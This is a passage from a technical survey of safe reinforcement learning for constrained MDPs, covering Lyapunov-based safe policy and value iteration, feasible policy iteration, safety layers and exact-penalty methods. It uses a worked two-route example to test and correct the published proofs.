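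The linear programme's solution sets ε to 0 in every state but one. Where ε is 0, the new policy cannot raise the average next allowance. It can take on more harm only in the state the baseline visits least, where a better decision usually helps little.

The programme has no solution at p = 0, where SPI would begin. The baseline never visits the hazard state, so an auxiliary cost there uses no slack, and the total auxiliary cost can grow without limit. Chow and colleagues note that ε = 0 always satisfies the constraint if the baseline is feasible, but this does not ensure that a maximum exists. If the designer puts an auxiliary cost of 0.25 on the start state and M on the hazard state, the largest permitted p is 0.25/(1 + M), which is 0.25 for M = 0, 0.125 for M = 1 and 0.0025 for M = 99. Raising ε in one state without lowering it in any other can therefore shrink the set of permitted policies.

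The constant version avoids both problems. As long as some slack remains, ε is positive in every state, so the agent can shift a little probability towards a lower-cost action. SPI with a constant auxiliary cost can therefore stop only when the policy has used the whole budget or when no change of action in any single state would lower the cost.

### A budget used in the wrong place

A policy can use the whole budget and still be suboptimal. Suppose the agent must make a second trip after reaching the goal of the first. On the second trip the long route again costs 6, but the short route costs 5 and again passes through a hazard with a constraint cost of 1. The total budget for both trips is still 0.25. Let p and q be the probabilities of taking the short route on the first and second trips. The expected cost is 12 − 4p − q, and the budget requires p + q ≤ 0.25. Each unit of constraint cost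 saves 4 on the first trip but only 1 on the second, so the optimal policy uses the whole budget on the first trip, with p = 0.25, q = 0 and an expected cost of 11.

SPI with a constant auxiliary cost starts at p = q = 0. A run now has four steps, so ε is 0.0625 in every state. At each fork, the hazard's allowance exceeds the safe state's by 1, so condition 1 lets the probability of the short route rise by ε. Both p and q rise to 0.0625 in the first round and to 0.09375 in the second. They each approach 0.125, where the cost is 11.375, so SPI achieves five eighths of the cost reduction that the budget allows.

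More rounds of SPI do not help. A better policy would have a lower q and a higher p, but at each fork SPI chooses the lowest-cost probabilities that the fork's own limit permits. Lowering q would raise the cost of the second trip, so SPI never frees budget at the second fork, and without slack it cannot raise p at the first. SPI can allocate unused budget, but it has no step that moves budget from one state to another where it would reduce the cost more.

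The linear programme for occupancy measures and the Lagrangian both make this comparison. With a common multiplier between 1 and 4 per unit of harm, only the first short route is worth taking. SPI has no common multiplier across states, and its result depends on where the slack goes in early rounds. Putting all of it on the first fork gives the optimum at once, while putting it on the second leaves the cost permanently at 11.75. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimum, although they report near-optimal results in many experiments.

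### Safe value iteration

SVI works with a Q-function, Q(x,a), which estimates the total cost of taking action a in state x and acting well afterwards. It starts from any guess Q₀ and a Lyapunov function L₀ with an auxiliary cost of 0. Each round k does the following:

1. In every state, find the action probabilities that minimise the average of Q_k among those that meet condition 1 for L_k. These form the policy π_k.
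2. Update the estimate: Q_{k+1}(x,a) is c(x,a) plus the expected value, over the next state x′, of the minimum just found there.
3. Take π_k as the new baseline, choose an auxiliary cost, and compute L_{k+1}.

SVI uses value iteration for the cost, so it skips SPI's full evaluation of the policy's cost. Step 3 still uses policy evaluation for the harm to come under π_k, because the allowances depend on that harm.

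The claims in Proposition 2 are feasibility and convergence. The feasibility proof is the same as for SPI and does not depend on the accuracy of Q. Even if the cost estimates are far off, the agent can only choose among permitted probabilities, so a wrong estimate can raise a policy's cost but cannot make the policy unsafe.

The proof assumes a feasible start, and the appendix takes the first policy to be feasible. The algorithm's listing requires only Q₀ and L₀ as inputs. But a Lyapunov function with zero auxiliary cost is the future harm under some baseline policy, and it is within the budget at the start only if that policy is feasible. In practice, SVI therefore needs a known feasible policy, as SPI does.

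Proposition 2 does not include monotone improvement. The appendix introduces a derivation of "monotonic improvement on value estimation" but does not contain one, and the policies can get worse. In the two-route example, suppose the baseline takes the short route with probability 0.2, at a cost of 5.2. L₀ permits any p up to 0.2. If Q₀ wrongly assigns the short route a higher cost than the long one, SVI chooses p = 0, and the cost rises to 6. If the estimates are correct from the next round on and the auxiliary cost is constant, p then has to rise through 0.125 and 0.1875 again.

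The convergence result is also weaker than its name suggests. Every run ends after at most T̄ steps, so the initial guess no longer affects the estimate after T̄ rounds. From then on, the estimate equals the cost of a run in which the agent uses the latest policy at the first step, the one before it at the second step, and so on. The proof shows that the estimate approaches the cost of such a sequence of policies, but not that the policies converge, which would require the Lyapunov functions to converge too.

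### The amount of computation

Chow and colleagues compare the computation needed by the safe algorithms with that needed by the linear programme for occupancy measures. For n non-terminal states and m actions, the safe algorithms solve n linear programmes with m variables each and update the value functions in every round. Chow and colleagues put the total for K rounds at the order of K · (n·m³ + n²·m²), against n³·m³ for the occupancy-measure programme. In a grid world of 625 cells with four actions, ignoring constant factors, that is about 6.3 million operations per round against 15.6 billion in total. On these figures, the safe algorithms need less computation if they finish within about 2,500 rounds.

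Whether SPI and SVI need less computation than the occupancy-measure programme depends on K, the number of rounds they take. The paper gives a worst case for SVI of the order of T̄ rounds, or 200 in the grid world, at which SVI would need clearly less computation than the programme. The worst case for SPI is of the order of n · m · T̄ · log T̄, more than two million rounds in the same grid, and SPI would then need about a thousand times as much computation as the programme. According to the paper, K should be far smaller in practice, and both algorithms finished sooner than the programme in the paper's own timing.

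The worst-case counts are doubtful because they come from general works on dynamic programming, where the set of permitted policies stays the same, whereas SPI and SVI change it after every round. Ordinary policy iteration also has only finitely many deterministic policies to try, but SPI's policies are usually randomised. In the two-route example with a constant auxiliary cost, SPI needs eight rounds to bring p within 0.001 of its optimal value and never reaches it exactly. The number of rounds therefore depends on the desired accuracy, which neither count includes.

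The comparison of work is also between an exact solution and a feasible policy that may be some distance from it.

### The performance bound

Appendix C.6 of the paper offers a bound on that distance for SPI. It rests on a lemma about two policies, π and π′. Let Λ be the expected total, over a run of π, of the change in one-step cost estimates when the agent uses the action probabilities of π′ instead. The actual change in cost, C(π′) − C(π), differs from Λ by at most an error term E. This term grows with the distance between the policies and with the length of runs. From the lemma, Chow and colleagues conclude that SPI's final policy is suboptimal by at most

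T̄ · C_max − C(π₀) − Σₖ max{ 0, Λₖ − Eₖ },

where C_max is the largest cost of a single step and the sum runs over the rounds.

The agent here minimises a cost, but the signs fit a problem in which it maximises a reward. A step of SPI makes Λ negative or zero, and E is never negative, so every term in the sum is 0. This leaves T̄ · C_max − C(π₀), which does not depend on the number of rounds and shrinks as the initial policy gets worse.

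A variant of the two-route example shows that the bound is false as printed. If each step costs 3 on the long route and 1 on the short route, the totals are still 6 and 2. T̄ · C_max is then 6, which is also the cost of always taking the long route. The bound is therefore 0, which would make every later policy optimal. But after one round with a constant auxiliary cost, SPI's policy has a cost of 5.5, which is 0.5 above the optimum.

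The lemma does support a corrected statement. After any number of rounds, the cost of SPI's policy is at most

C(π₀) − Σₖ max{ 0, −Λₖ − Eₖ }.

In the first round of the example, Λ is −0.5 and E is 0.25, so the corrected bound guarantees a saving of 0.25, half of the actual saving. Bounding the distance to the optimum would still require subtracting a lower bound on the optimal cost, such as the cost of the best policy without a budget. That cost is 2 in the example, which gives a bound of 3.75 when the true distance is 0.5.

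### Other ways to hand out slack

Satija and colleagues limit each update by how much harm the agent has incurred so far, and they prove improvement by nearly the same argument as for SPI. The old policy satisfies the limits used to choose the new one, so the new one can be no worse. They also show that a policy that is feasible from every state, not just the start state, can be updated in larger steps without losing feasibility.

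*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) gives a version for deterministic policies. In every state, the harm to come may not exceed that of a given threshold policy. From the current policy π, the algorithm permits an action a in state x if the expected harm from taking a once and then following π is at most J(x) + Θ(x), where J(x) is the harm to come under π and Θ(x) is the slack for that state. The next policy is the best one that uses only permitted actions. With Θ = 0, every permitted policy is at least as safe as π in every state, and the sequence of policies improves monotonically.

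Chang also proposes a less strict version that sets Θ(x) to (1 − β) times the difference between the threshold and J(x), where β is the discount factor for harm. Chang states that this keeps every policy within the threshold, but a small counterexample contradicts the claim. Let β be 0.9, and suppose the current policy moves from x to y and then incurs a harm of 1, which gives J(x) = 0.9. The threshold policy moves from x to another state with a harm of 1, so the threshold at x is also 0.9 and there is no slack. At y, the threshold policy would incur a harm of 2, so Θ(y) is 0.1. That permits an action at y with a harm of 1.05. The harm to come from x is then 0.945, which exceeds the threshold of 0.9.

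The slack at y is not available to an agent that arrives there from x. A Lyapunov function avoids this mistake by adding up the auxiliary costs along the run and comparing the total with the budget at the start.

### Feasible policy iteration and its claim to be first

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, later revised) introduces feasible policy iteration (FPI), which solves a different safety problem. The limit applies at every time step rather than to an expected total, and the theory covers finite problems with a deterministic environment and policy. From some states, a violation may be unavoidable. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which it never violates the limit, and FPI is designed to find the largest possible region and the best policy within it.

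The algorithm represents the region with a feasibility function, which is 0 inside the region and positive outside. One example is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γᴺ is 0 if none ever occurs. Each round of FPI evaluates the reward still to come under the current policy, computes the feasibility function, and then updates the policy. Outside the region, the agent picks the action that lowers the feasibility function most. Inside, it picks the most rewarding action among those that keep it in the region.

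In the two-route example, the limit would be that the agent may never enter the hazard state. Suppose the first policy takes the short route and γ is 0.99. The feasibility function is then 1 at the hazard state, 0.99 at the start and 0 at the safe state. Since the start is outside the region, the agent switches to the long route, and in the next round the start belongs to the region. From then on, only the long route keeps the agent inside the region. FPI can recover from an unsafe first policy, which SPI cannot, but it does not let the agent take a risk one time in four.

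Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and that the value function never decreases at any state inside it. Each round multiplies the feasibility function's distance from its optimum by at most γ. The value function approaches the best value possible without leaving the first policy's region at the same rate. Any later policy can be treated as the first, so the result still applies as the region grows. With γ = 0.99 the guaranteed rate is slow, taking about 69 rounds to halve the error, but in a finite problem FPI reaches the optimum after finitely many rounds.

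This result is stronger than SPI's, but the problem is easier. Once the largest feasible region is known, the permitted actions in each state are those that lead back into it, and the choice made in one state doesn't limit the choices in others. The example with two trips has no equivalent here, because there is no shared budget to misallocate.

For larger problems, Yang and colleagues replace the exact functions with neural networks and treat a state and action as safe if the estimated feasibility value is below 0.1. The proofs do not cover this version. It had no violations over three training runs on each of four control tasks, while each of the four comparison methods violated the limit on at least one task. Constrained Policy Optimization violated it in every test episode of a lane-keeping task. On robot navigation, the neural network version's violations were lower than those of existing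 methods but not strictly zero.

Yang and colleagues call FPI "the first foundational dynamic programming algorithm for safe RL", which is wrong if taken broadly. SPI, a policy iteration with proofs of feasibility and monotone improvement, appeared in 2018. *Deep adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) described a policy iteration for state constraints, with a convergence proof for the tabular case. Shengbo Eben Li co-wrote both that paper and the one on FPI. Chang reviews further work on CMDPs, including dynamic-programming equations by Chen and Blankenship, a value iteration by Chen and Feinberg, and another by Piunovskiy and Mao for randomised policies.

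Yang and colleagues cite the Lyapunov method, but they group it with "iterative unconstrained RL", which they criticize for its extra outer loop and its lack of guarantees for intermediate policies. Neither criticism fits SPI, which has no outer loop over a multiplier and whose main guarantee is about the intermediate policies. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that none of the other algorithms described here comes with a proof that, from any starting policy, the feasible region grows to the largest possible one at a geometric rate.

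## Lyapunov constraints with neural networks

SPI and SVI require knowing every transition probability and storing a separate table entry for every state. Chow and colleagues remove both requirements in two other algorithms, safe DPI and safe DQN, which use neural networks to learn from recorded steps. Safe DPI adapts SPI, and safe DQN adapts SVI. Safe DQN is named after the deep Q-network, a neural network that approximates a Q-function. A 2019 extension covers continuous actions, such as a robot's speed.

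These algorithms still use a limit in every state, but the proof of feasibility applies to them only if the networks are exact. If the estimated harm is wrong, the agent can go over budget while its estimates stay within budget.

### Learning the limits from experience

Take a constant auxiliary cost ε, and define the state-action Lyapunov function as

Q_L(x,a) = d(x) + ε + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′).

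Condition 1 then becomes

Σₐ ( π(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) · Q_L(x,a) ≤ ε.

The transition probabilities appear only inside Q_L, so an agent that can estimate Q_L doesn't need them. Chow and colleagues split Q_L into Q_D + ε · Q_T. Q_D(x,a) is the expected constraint cost if the agent takes action a in state x and then follows the baseline, and Q_T(x,a) is the expected number of steps until the run ends. One network estimates Q_D, another estimates Q_T, and a third estimates Q, the expected cost. The estimates of Q_D and Q_T at the start state also give the auxiliary cost, since they determine the unused budget and the expected length of a run.

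The agent stores every step in a replay buffer and trains the networks on random batches from it. The training target for Q_D is the constraint cost of the recorded step plus the network's own estimate at the next state, averaged over the baseline's action probabilities. The target for Q_T is the same with a 1 in place of the constraint cost. Since these targets use the baseline's probabilities and not the action the agent took next, steps from older policies remain usable. For Q, safe DPI uses a target that evaluates the current policy, as SPI does, while safe DQN uses the best permitted probabilities at the next state, as SVI does.

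To improve the policy, the agent solves a small linear programme for each sampled state, choosing the action probabilities that minimise the average Q subject to the limit above. The solutions cover only the sampled states, so the agent trains a policy network to reproduce them, a step called policy distillation. The training loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policy network later becomes the new baseline. In the 2018 experiments this happened every 50 iterations, each with one episode and ten training steps.

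Safe DPI can also take a partial step by mixing the old policy with the new one. With exact values, the mixture is safe because the limit is linear in the action probabilities and both policies satisfy it.

In the two-route example, if the baseline always takes the long route, exact networks give the limit p ≤ 0.125, the same as SPI with a constant auxiliary cost. But this baseline never produces data about the short route. The agent has to take the short route sometimes to learn how harmful it is, which uses some of the budget.

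### A multiplier in every state

For large action sets, Chow and colleagues suggest an approximation that avoids the linear programme. They add an entropy term with weight τ to the objective, which favours spreading probability over several actions. The best policy then has a closed form:

π(a|x) ∝ exp( −( Q(x,a) + λ(x) · Q_L(x,a) ) / τ ).

As τ approaches 0, this policy approaches the solution of the linear programme. The Lagrange multiplier λ(x) for the limit in state x is 0 if the limit does not bind. Otherwise, it is the value that makes the new policy's average Q_L equal the baseline's average plus ε. The agent can find it by binary search, because raising λ(x) lowers the new policy's average. The paper's appendix has a sign error here. It sets the sum of these quantities to 0, which is impossible if they are positive.

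With τ = 0.1 in the two-route example, the limit p ≤ 0.125 requires a multiplier of about 4.19 at the start, close to the 4 of the original problem. The entropy term removes the tie that made a fixed charge fail, so each multiplier now gives a single p. However, p is still sensitive to the multiplier, rising from 0.125 to 0.28 when the multiplier is lowered by 0.1.

The method therefore uses one multiplier for each state whose limit binds. It still counts as primal because the agent computes the multipliers each time from the current networks and the limit, instead of adjusting them from round to round.

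The same appendix handles continuous actions by approximating Q and Q_L as quadratic functions of the action. The policy is then a normal distribution, but finding λ(x) generally requires numerical integration over all actions.

### Projecting the policy parameters

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) switches to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy network directly, and combines the Lyapunov limits with two of them. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) follows the gradient of a learned Q-function to train a policy that outputs a single action, and it can reuse old data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a randomised policy on fresh data. The paper uses the form of PPO that penalises large policy changes, not the form that clips them. The costs are discounted, so the constant auxiliary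 cost is (1 − γ) times the unused budget.

Parameter projection looks for a change Δ in the parameters that solves

minimise u·Δ + (β/2) · Δ·HΔ subject to v(x)·Δ ≤ ε in every state x.

Here u is the gradient of the expected cost, and v(x) is the gradient of the policy's average Q_L in state x. Both are first-order approximations around the baseline. The term with H approximates the distance between the old and new policies, and β sets its weight.

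With continuous states there are infinitely many limits. Chow and colleagues replace them by one limit on the average over sampled states, v̄·Δ ≤ ε, which makes the problem solvable in closed form:

Δ = −H⁻¹( u + λv̄ ) / β, with λ = max{ 0, ( −βε − v̄·H⁻¹u ) / ( v̄·H⁻¹v̄ ) }.

The PPO version follows this direction with a chosen learning rate. The DDPG version uses λ to weight the gradient of harm against the gradient of cost. It leaves out H⁻¹, so its step may not exactly satisfy even the approximate limit.

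The 2019 paper shows that the averaged limit is equivalent to the constraint in CPO. Parameter projection is therefore close to CPO without its line search, which shortens steps that are too large. Parameter projection also gives up the defining feature of the Lyapunov method, because harm below the limit in one state can offset harm above the limit in another.

In the example with two trips, SPI got stuck at p = q = 0.125 because each fork had its own limit. Averaging over the two forks gives p + q ≤ 0.25 instead, so the agent can move budget from the second trip to the first and reach the optimum. But in general the average uses the states that the baseline visits, and the new policy may visit others, so the averaged limit does not guarantee feasibility.

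### Projecting the action

Action projection keeps a separate limit in every state. The policy network proposes an action, and a final layer, the safety layer, replaces it with the closest action that meets the limit. If the policy proposes a_θ and the baseline would take a_B, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a − a_θ‖² subject to g·(a − a_B) ≤ ε,

where g is the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, taken at a_B. The original limit is Q_L(x,a) − Q_L(x,a_B) ≤ ε, and the layer uses its first-order approximation. The solution is

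a = a_θ − λg, with λ = max{ 0, ( g·(a_θ − a_B) − ε ) / (g·g) }.

Chow and colleagues print a plus sign before λg, which would double the violation instead of removing it.

For example, the action could be a robot's speed, with the baseline choosing 1 metre per second and the policy proposing 2. If g is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, then λ is 1.2 and the layer lowers the speed to 1.4 metres per second.

Both the DDPG and PPO versions use the policy gradient for the cost alone, and the layer enforces the limit. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution, the layer has to project both the mean and the standard deviation. With several constraints, the closed form works only if at most one binds at a time. Otherwise, the layer needs a quadratic-programming solver.

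The layer acts in every state the agent visits, including states that were never in a training batch, and no distillation follows it. The deployed controller must therefore include the baseline policy and the constraint network as well as the policy network. The 2019 paper describes the two projections as alternatives, but its algorithm listing for parameter projection also ends with the safety layer.

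### What remains of the guarantee

The chain of inequalities behind the feasibility proof still gives a weaker result if condition 1 fails slightly. Let L be any learned function that is 0 at the terminal state and at most d₀ at the start. Let η(x) be the amount by which condition 1 fails for the new policy π in state x, or 0 if it holds. Adding up the failures along a run gives

D(π) ≤ d₀ + Σₓ N_π(x) · η(x),

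where N_π(x) is the expected number of visits to x under π. Neither of Chow and colleagues' papers states this bound. With a budget of 5 and runs of 200 steps, a failure of only 0.01 in every state allows up to 2 extra units of harm. The papers themselves claim safety during training only if approximation errors are small.

Suppose the constraint network estimates the hazard's cost as 0.8 instead of 1, and everything else is exact. The agent then overestimates both its unused budget and how much each unit of that budget lets it raise the probability of taking the short route. If that probability is currently p, the next update changes it to p + (0.3125 − p)/2.

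| Round | p, which equals the actual harm | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.219 |
| Limit | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The policy is infeasible from the third round on and ends up 25 per cent over budget. The bound above gives exactly this figure, since condition 1 fails by 0.2 at the hazard state and the agent goes there with probability 0.3125. The estimated harm never exceeds 0.25, so it gives the agent no signal to correct the policy.

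Measuring the total harm in actual runs would prevent this. If the agent computes the unused budget from measured harm and uses the faulty network only for the local limit, p approaches 0.25 from below. However, distinguishing a harm of 0.3125 from one of 0.25 by two standard errors takes about 220 runs of the same policy.

Random errors may also be more harmful than they look. The linear programme selects actions that do well on its objective and appear to meet the limit, so it tends to favour actions whose harm the network underestimates.

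**States outside the batch and distillation.** The linear programme enforces the limit only in sampled states. In other states the policy network has to generalise, and even in sampled states it only approximates the solution. The distillation loss does not depend on whether an error is safe or unsafe. If the target is p = 0.25, an unsafe output of 0.30 has a loss of 0.0016, while a safe output of 0.20 has a slightly higher loss of 0.0018.

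Linearising the constraint can let a policy exceed the true limit. In the robot example, suppose the true harm is 0.25 times the square of the speed. Its gradient at the baseline speed is 0.5, as before, but driving at 1.4 adds 0.24, more than the permitted 0.2. Parameter projection has the same problem. Let the two-route policy be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with the baseline at p = 0.125. The largest step that the approximate limit allows gives p = 0.31, which is 24 per cent over budget. A larger β gives smaller steps and reduces this error.

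An infeasible baseline exceeds the budget, which makes ε negative, so every state's limit requires a reduction in harm. The linear programme then has no solution in a state where the agent has no safer choice, such as the hazard state of the two-route example. Even if the agent ignores such states and applies the limit only at the start state, a baseline with p = 0.5 moves to 0.375, then to 0.3125, and approaches 0.25 without reaching it. This matters in practice because the 2018 experiments began with a randomised baseline, although the algorithm listings require a feasible one.

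The 2019 paper adds two practical remedies. If the policy becomes infeasible, a safeguard update ignores the cost and follows the gradient that reduces harm. A high learning rate speeds up the recovery but may make the policy overly cautious. The designer can also tighten the budget to d₀(1 − δ), where δ is a safety margin. In the example with the underestimated hazard, a margin of 20 per cent cancels the error exactly, but the designer has to know the size of the error to choose that margin. Neither remedy restores the proof, and on the paper's robot-navigation task all the algorithms settled above the limit, which the paper attributes partly to approximation error.

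### Later Lyapunov and budget methods

Kushwaha and Biron still list the validity of learned Lyapunov functions as an open problem, both under approximation and when the agent meets data unlike its training data. Some of the later methods they review deal with data collection or uncertainty. Huh and Yang (2020) limit the probability of unsafe behaviour and use a separate policy to explore along the boundary of the safe set, which should produce data where errors in the limits matter most. Jeddi and colleagues use a Transformer, a neural network that can draw on a long history of observations, to predict the mean and variance of constraint violations over a time horizon. The agent then prefers actions for which both are low. This makes it more cautious where it is uncertain, but the prediction is also learned and can be wrong.

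Other methods change how the limits enter the policy update. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* puts them into the objective as a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches a limit. The barrier keeps the policy some distance from the estimated limit, which helps only if that distance is larger than the estimation error. The backward value functions of Satija and colleagues require estimating the harm so far as well as the harm to come, which adds another possible source of error.

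Simpler function approximators allow stronger guarantees. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses linear approximation and proves that the number of episodes in which the agent falls back on a known safe policy grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) avoids the baseline. Its agent learns offline, from a fixed dataset, and treats the remaining budget δ as part of the state. In the simplest version, a step with constraint cost c changes the budget to (δ − c)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. The agent may take an action only if some policy could keep the expected harm after that action at or below δ.

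That lowest harm does not depend on the policy the agent is improving, so this method needs only one cost network for all policies and budgets, whereas a Lyapunov method has to estimate harm again for each new baseline. Tracking the exact remaining budget works only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, an unlucky transition can leave less budget than even the safest policy needs, so Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity.

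The restriction permits or forbids each action but does not limit its probability, which can worsen performance. In the two-route example, a rule that permits the short route at the start also permits taking it every time, with a harm of 1. If every permitted policy has to be feasible, as Brahmanage and Kumar intend, the rule must exclude the short route. The agent then always takes the long route at a cost of 6, while a Lyapunov limit with accurate estimates allows it to approach the optimal cost of 5.

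## What is proved: when a finite penalty can replace a constraint

Exact-penalty methods penalize the agent only for total harm above the budget, so they do not need a baseline policy or a separate limit in every state. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the penalized problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the constrained problem, provided the penalty per unit of excess harm is greater than the Lagrange multiplier. The proof takes a few lines, but it does not extend to neural networks. The P3O paper's version of the claim also includes a borderline case where it is false.

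### The penalty and its origin

The idea is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Burke, in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (1991), credits it to two papers on optimisation algorithms, by Eremin in *Soviet Mathematics Doklady* (1966) and Zangwill in *Management Science* (1967). Others, including Pietrzykowski (1969) and Han and Mangasarian (1979), gave further conditions under which such penalties work. Zhang and colleagues believe that P3O was the first method to apply exact penalties to constrained policy optimisation.

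For a CMDP, the penalised objective is

F(π) = C(π) + κ · max{ 0, D(π) − d₀ },

where κ is the penalty factor. In the two-route example, F is 6 − 4p as long as p is at most 0.25, and 6 − 4p + κ(p − 0.25) beyond that. Up to the budget, F falls by 4 for each unit of p. Beyond the budget, it changes by κ − 4 for each unit:

- If κ is above 4, F rises beyond the budget, so the minimum is at p = 0.25, the constrained optimum.
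- If κ is below 4, F keeps falling and the minimum is at p = 1, with four times the permitted harm.
- If κ is exactly 4, F is 5 for every p from 0.25 to 1, and all of these policies tie.

A fixed penalty of 4.1 for every visit to the hazard made the agent avoid the short route entirely, because it also applied to harm within the budget. When a penalty factor of 4.1 applies only to harm above the budget, the agent chooses p = 0.25, as it would with a factor of 1,000. The designer can therefore use any factor above the threshold without finding the threshold exactly.

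This is consistent with Zahavy and colleagues' result that no fixed reward function can express such problems, because the penalty depends on D(π), the policy's total expected harm, and so isn't a reward for particular states and actions. The agent has to estimate its total harm to know whether the penalty applies.

### Why a finite factor is enough

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof for convex problems. The proof uses two facts about an optimal policy π⋆ and its multiplier λ⋆. First, π⋆ minimises the Lagrangian C(π) + λ⋆ · (D(π) − d₀) over all policies. Second, λ⋆ · (D(π⋆) − d₀) = 0 (complementary slackness), so either the optimal policy uses the whole budget d₀ or λ⋆ is 0.

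Take any policy π that exceeds the budget, and let κ be larger than λ⋆. Then

F(π) = C(π) + κ · (D(π) − d₀)
> C(π) + λ⋆ · (D(π) − d₀)
≥ C(π⋆) + λ⋆ · (D(π⋆) − d₀)
= C(π⋆) = F(π⋆).

The first inequality holds because the overshoot is positive and κ is larger than λ⋆. The second follows from the first fact, and the equality after it follows from complementary slackness. So every policy over the budget has a higher F than π⋆ and cannot be a minimiser. Among feasible policies, F equals C. The penalised and constrained problems therefore have the same solutions.

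The threshold also has an economic interpretation. Let v(d) be the lowest cost any policy can reach with a budget of d. In a convex problem, each extra unit of budget lowers v by no more than the previous one, and at d₀ the next unit lowers it by at most λ⋆. An agent that exceeds the budget d₀ by u can therefore reduce its cost by at most λ⋆u, but it incurs a penalty of κu. If κ is greater than λ⋆, the penalty exceeds any saving.

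Since the multiplier falls or stays the same as the budget grows, a penalty factor that works for a tight budget also works for a looser one, but a factor that works for a loose budget may be too small for a tighter one. With several constraints, P3O uses the same κ for all of them, so κ has to exceed the largest multiplier. If the constraints are in different units, a factor just large enough for one may be far larger than necessary for another.

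The designer usually doesn't know λ⋆, but a policy strictly inside the budget gives an upper bound. Call it π₁. The Lagrangian at λ⋆ is no lower for π₁ than for π⋆, and rearranging this gives

λ⋆ ≤ ( C(π₁) − C(π⋆) ) / ( d₀ − D(π₁) ).

Any lower bound on the optimal cost can replace C(π⋆). In the two-route example, always taking the long route has a cost of 6 and leaves 0.25 of the budget unused. The cost is never below 2, so λ⋆ is at most (6 − 2)/0.25 = 16. A factor just above 16 is sure to work, though it is four times as large as necessary.

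**Factors close to the threshold.** Training never reaches the exact minimum of F, so the designer also needs to know how far an almost optimal policy can exceed the budget. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove that if F(π) is within ε of its minimum, π exceeds the budget by at most ε/(κ − λ⋆). With κ = 4.1 in the example, always taking the short route exceeds the budget by 0.75, even though it gives F = 5.075, only 0.075 above the minimum. With κ = 10, a policy equally close to the minimum exceeds the budget by at most 0.0125. Wolf and colleagues use a factor of at least 2λ⋆ + 2, which is 10 here.

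A very large factor also causes trouble, because the slope of F changes abruptly at the budget. If the agent adjusts p by gradient steps of size 0.01, each step below the budget raises p by 0.04. Above the budget, with κ = 100, a step would lower p by 0.96, so p drops from 0.28 to 0 and then takes seven steps to return to 0.28. With κ = 6, the downward step is 0.02, and p cycles between 0.24 and 0.28. Shrinking the steps over time removes the cycle in both cases, but the larger factor requires much smaller steps.

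### The borderline case in P3O's theorem

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that the two problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The two-route example contradicts this at κ = 4, where p = 1 minimises F but is not feasible.

Their theorem formally concerns the problem that P3O solves in each policy update, not the CMDP as a whole. But at this stage of the argument they still use the new policy's exact state frequencies, so by their Proposition 1 the update problem is the CMDP itself, up to a constant and a scaling factor. Discounting would change the threshold in the example but not remove the tie.

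The mistake is in the second half of the proof, Lemma 3, which has to show that every minimiser of F is feasible. Zhang and colleagues suppose that an infeasible policy minimises F and derive a chain of inequalities like the one above. Every inequality in the chain is weak, so it shows only that F is no higher at the constrained optimum than at the infeasible policy. They call this a contradiction, but both policies can minimise F, as they do when κ = 4.

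Requiring κ to be strictly larger than the largest multiplier makes the last step strict and repairs this part of the proof. Later in their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as requiring a κ "larger than" that multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues make the same error in their main text, where the theorem allows equality, but the proof in their appendix requires strict inequality. The error matters little in practice, because a designer would choose the exact multiplier only by accident, and a factor slightly above it already leaves F almost flat beyond the budget.

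### Quadratic penalties and barriers

The exact penalty depends on the kink at the budget, where the rate at which the penalty grows with harm jumps from 0 to κ. A minimum can sit at the kink whenever the rate needed to keep it there, here 4, lies between those two values. A smooth penalty has no kink, so it can be exact only if the budget doesn't affect the optimum.

A quadratic penalty adds κ times the square of the overshoot. In the two-route example, its slope at an overshoot of u is 2κu. The minimum is where this slope equals the saving of 4, which gives p = 0.25 + 2/κ when κ is at least 8/3. At the budget the penalty's slope is 0, so a small overshoot always lowers the penalized objective, and the minimizing policy violates the constraint for every finite κ.

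A logarithmic barrier instead approaches the budget from below. It adds −(1/t) · log(d₀ − D(π)) to the cost, which grows without bound as the policy approaches the budget and is undefined beyond it. In the example, the minimum is at p = 0.25 − 1/(4t) for t ≥ 1, so the policy stays within the budget but never uses all of it.

| Penalty | Minimising p | Expected cost | With a κ or t of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
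| Exact, κ above 4 | 0.25 | 5 | p = 0.25, cost 5 |
| Quadratic, weight κ | 0.25 + 2/κ | 5 − 8/κ | p = 0.27, cost 4.92 |
| Logarithmic barrier, weight 1/t | 0.25 − 1/(4t) | 5 + 1/t | p = 0.2475, cost 5.01 |

With both smooth penalties, the minimum approaches the constrained solution as κ or t grows, but it becomes harder to find. The curvature at the minimum is 2κ for the quadratic penalty and 16t for the barrier, so gradient steps have to shrink.

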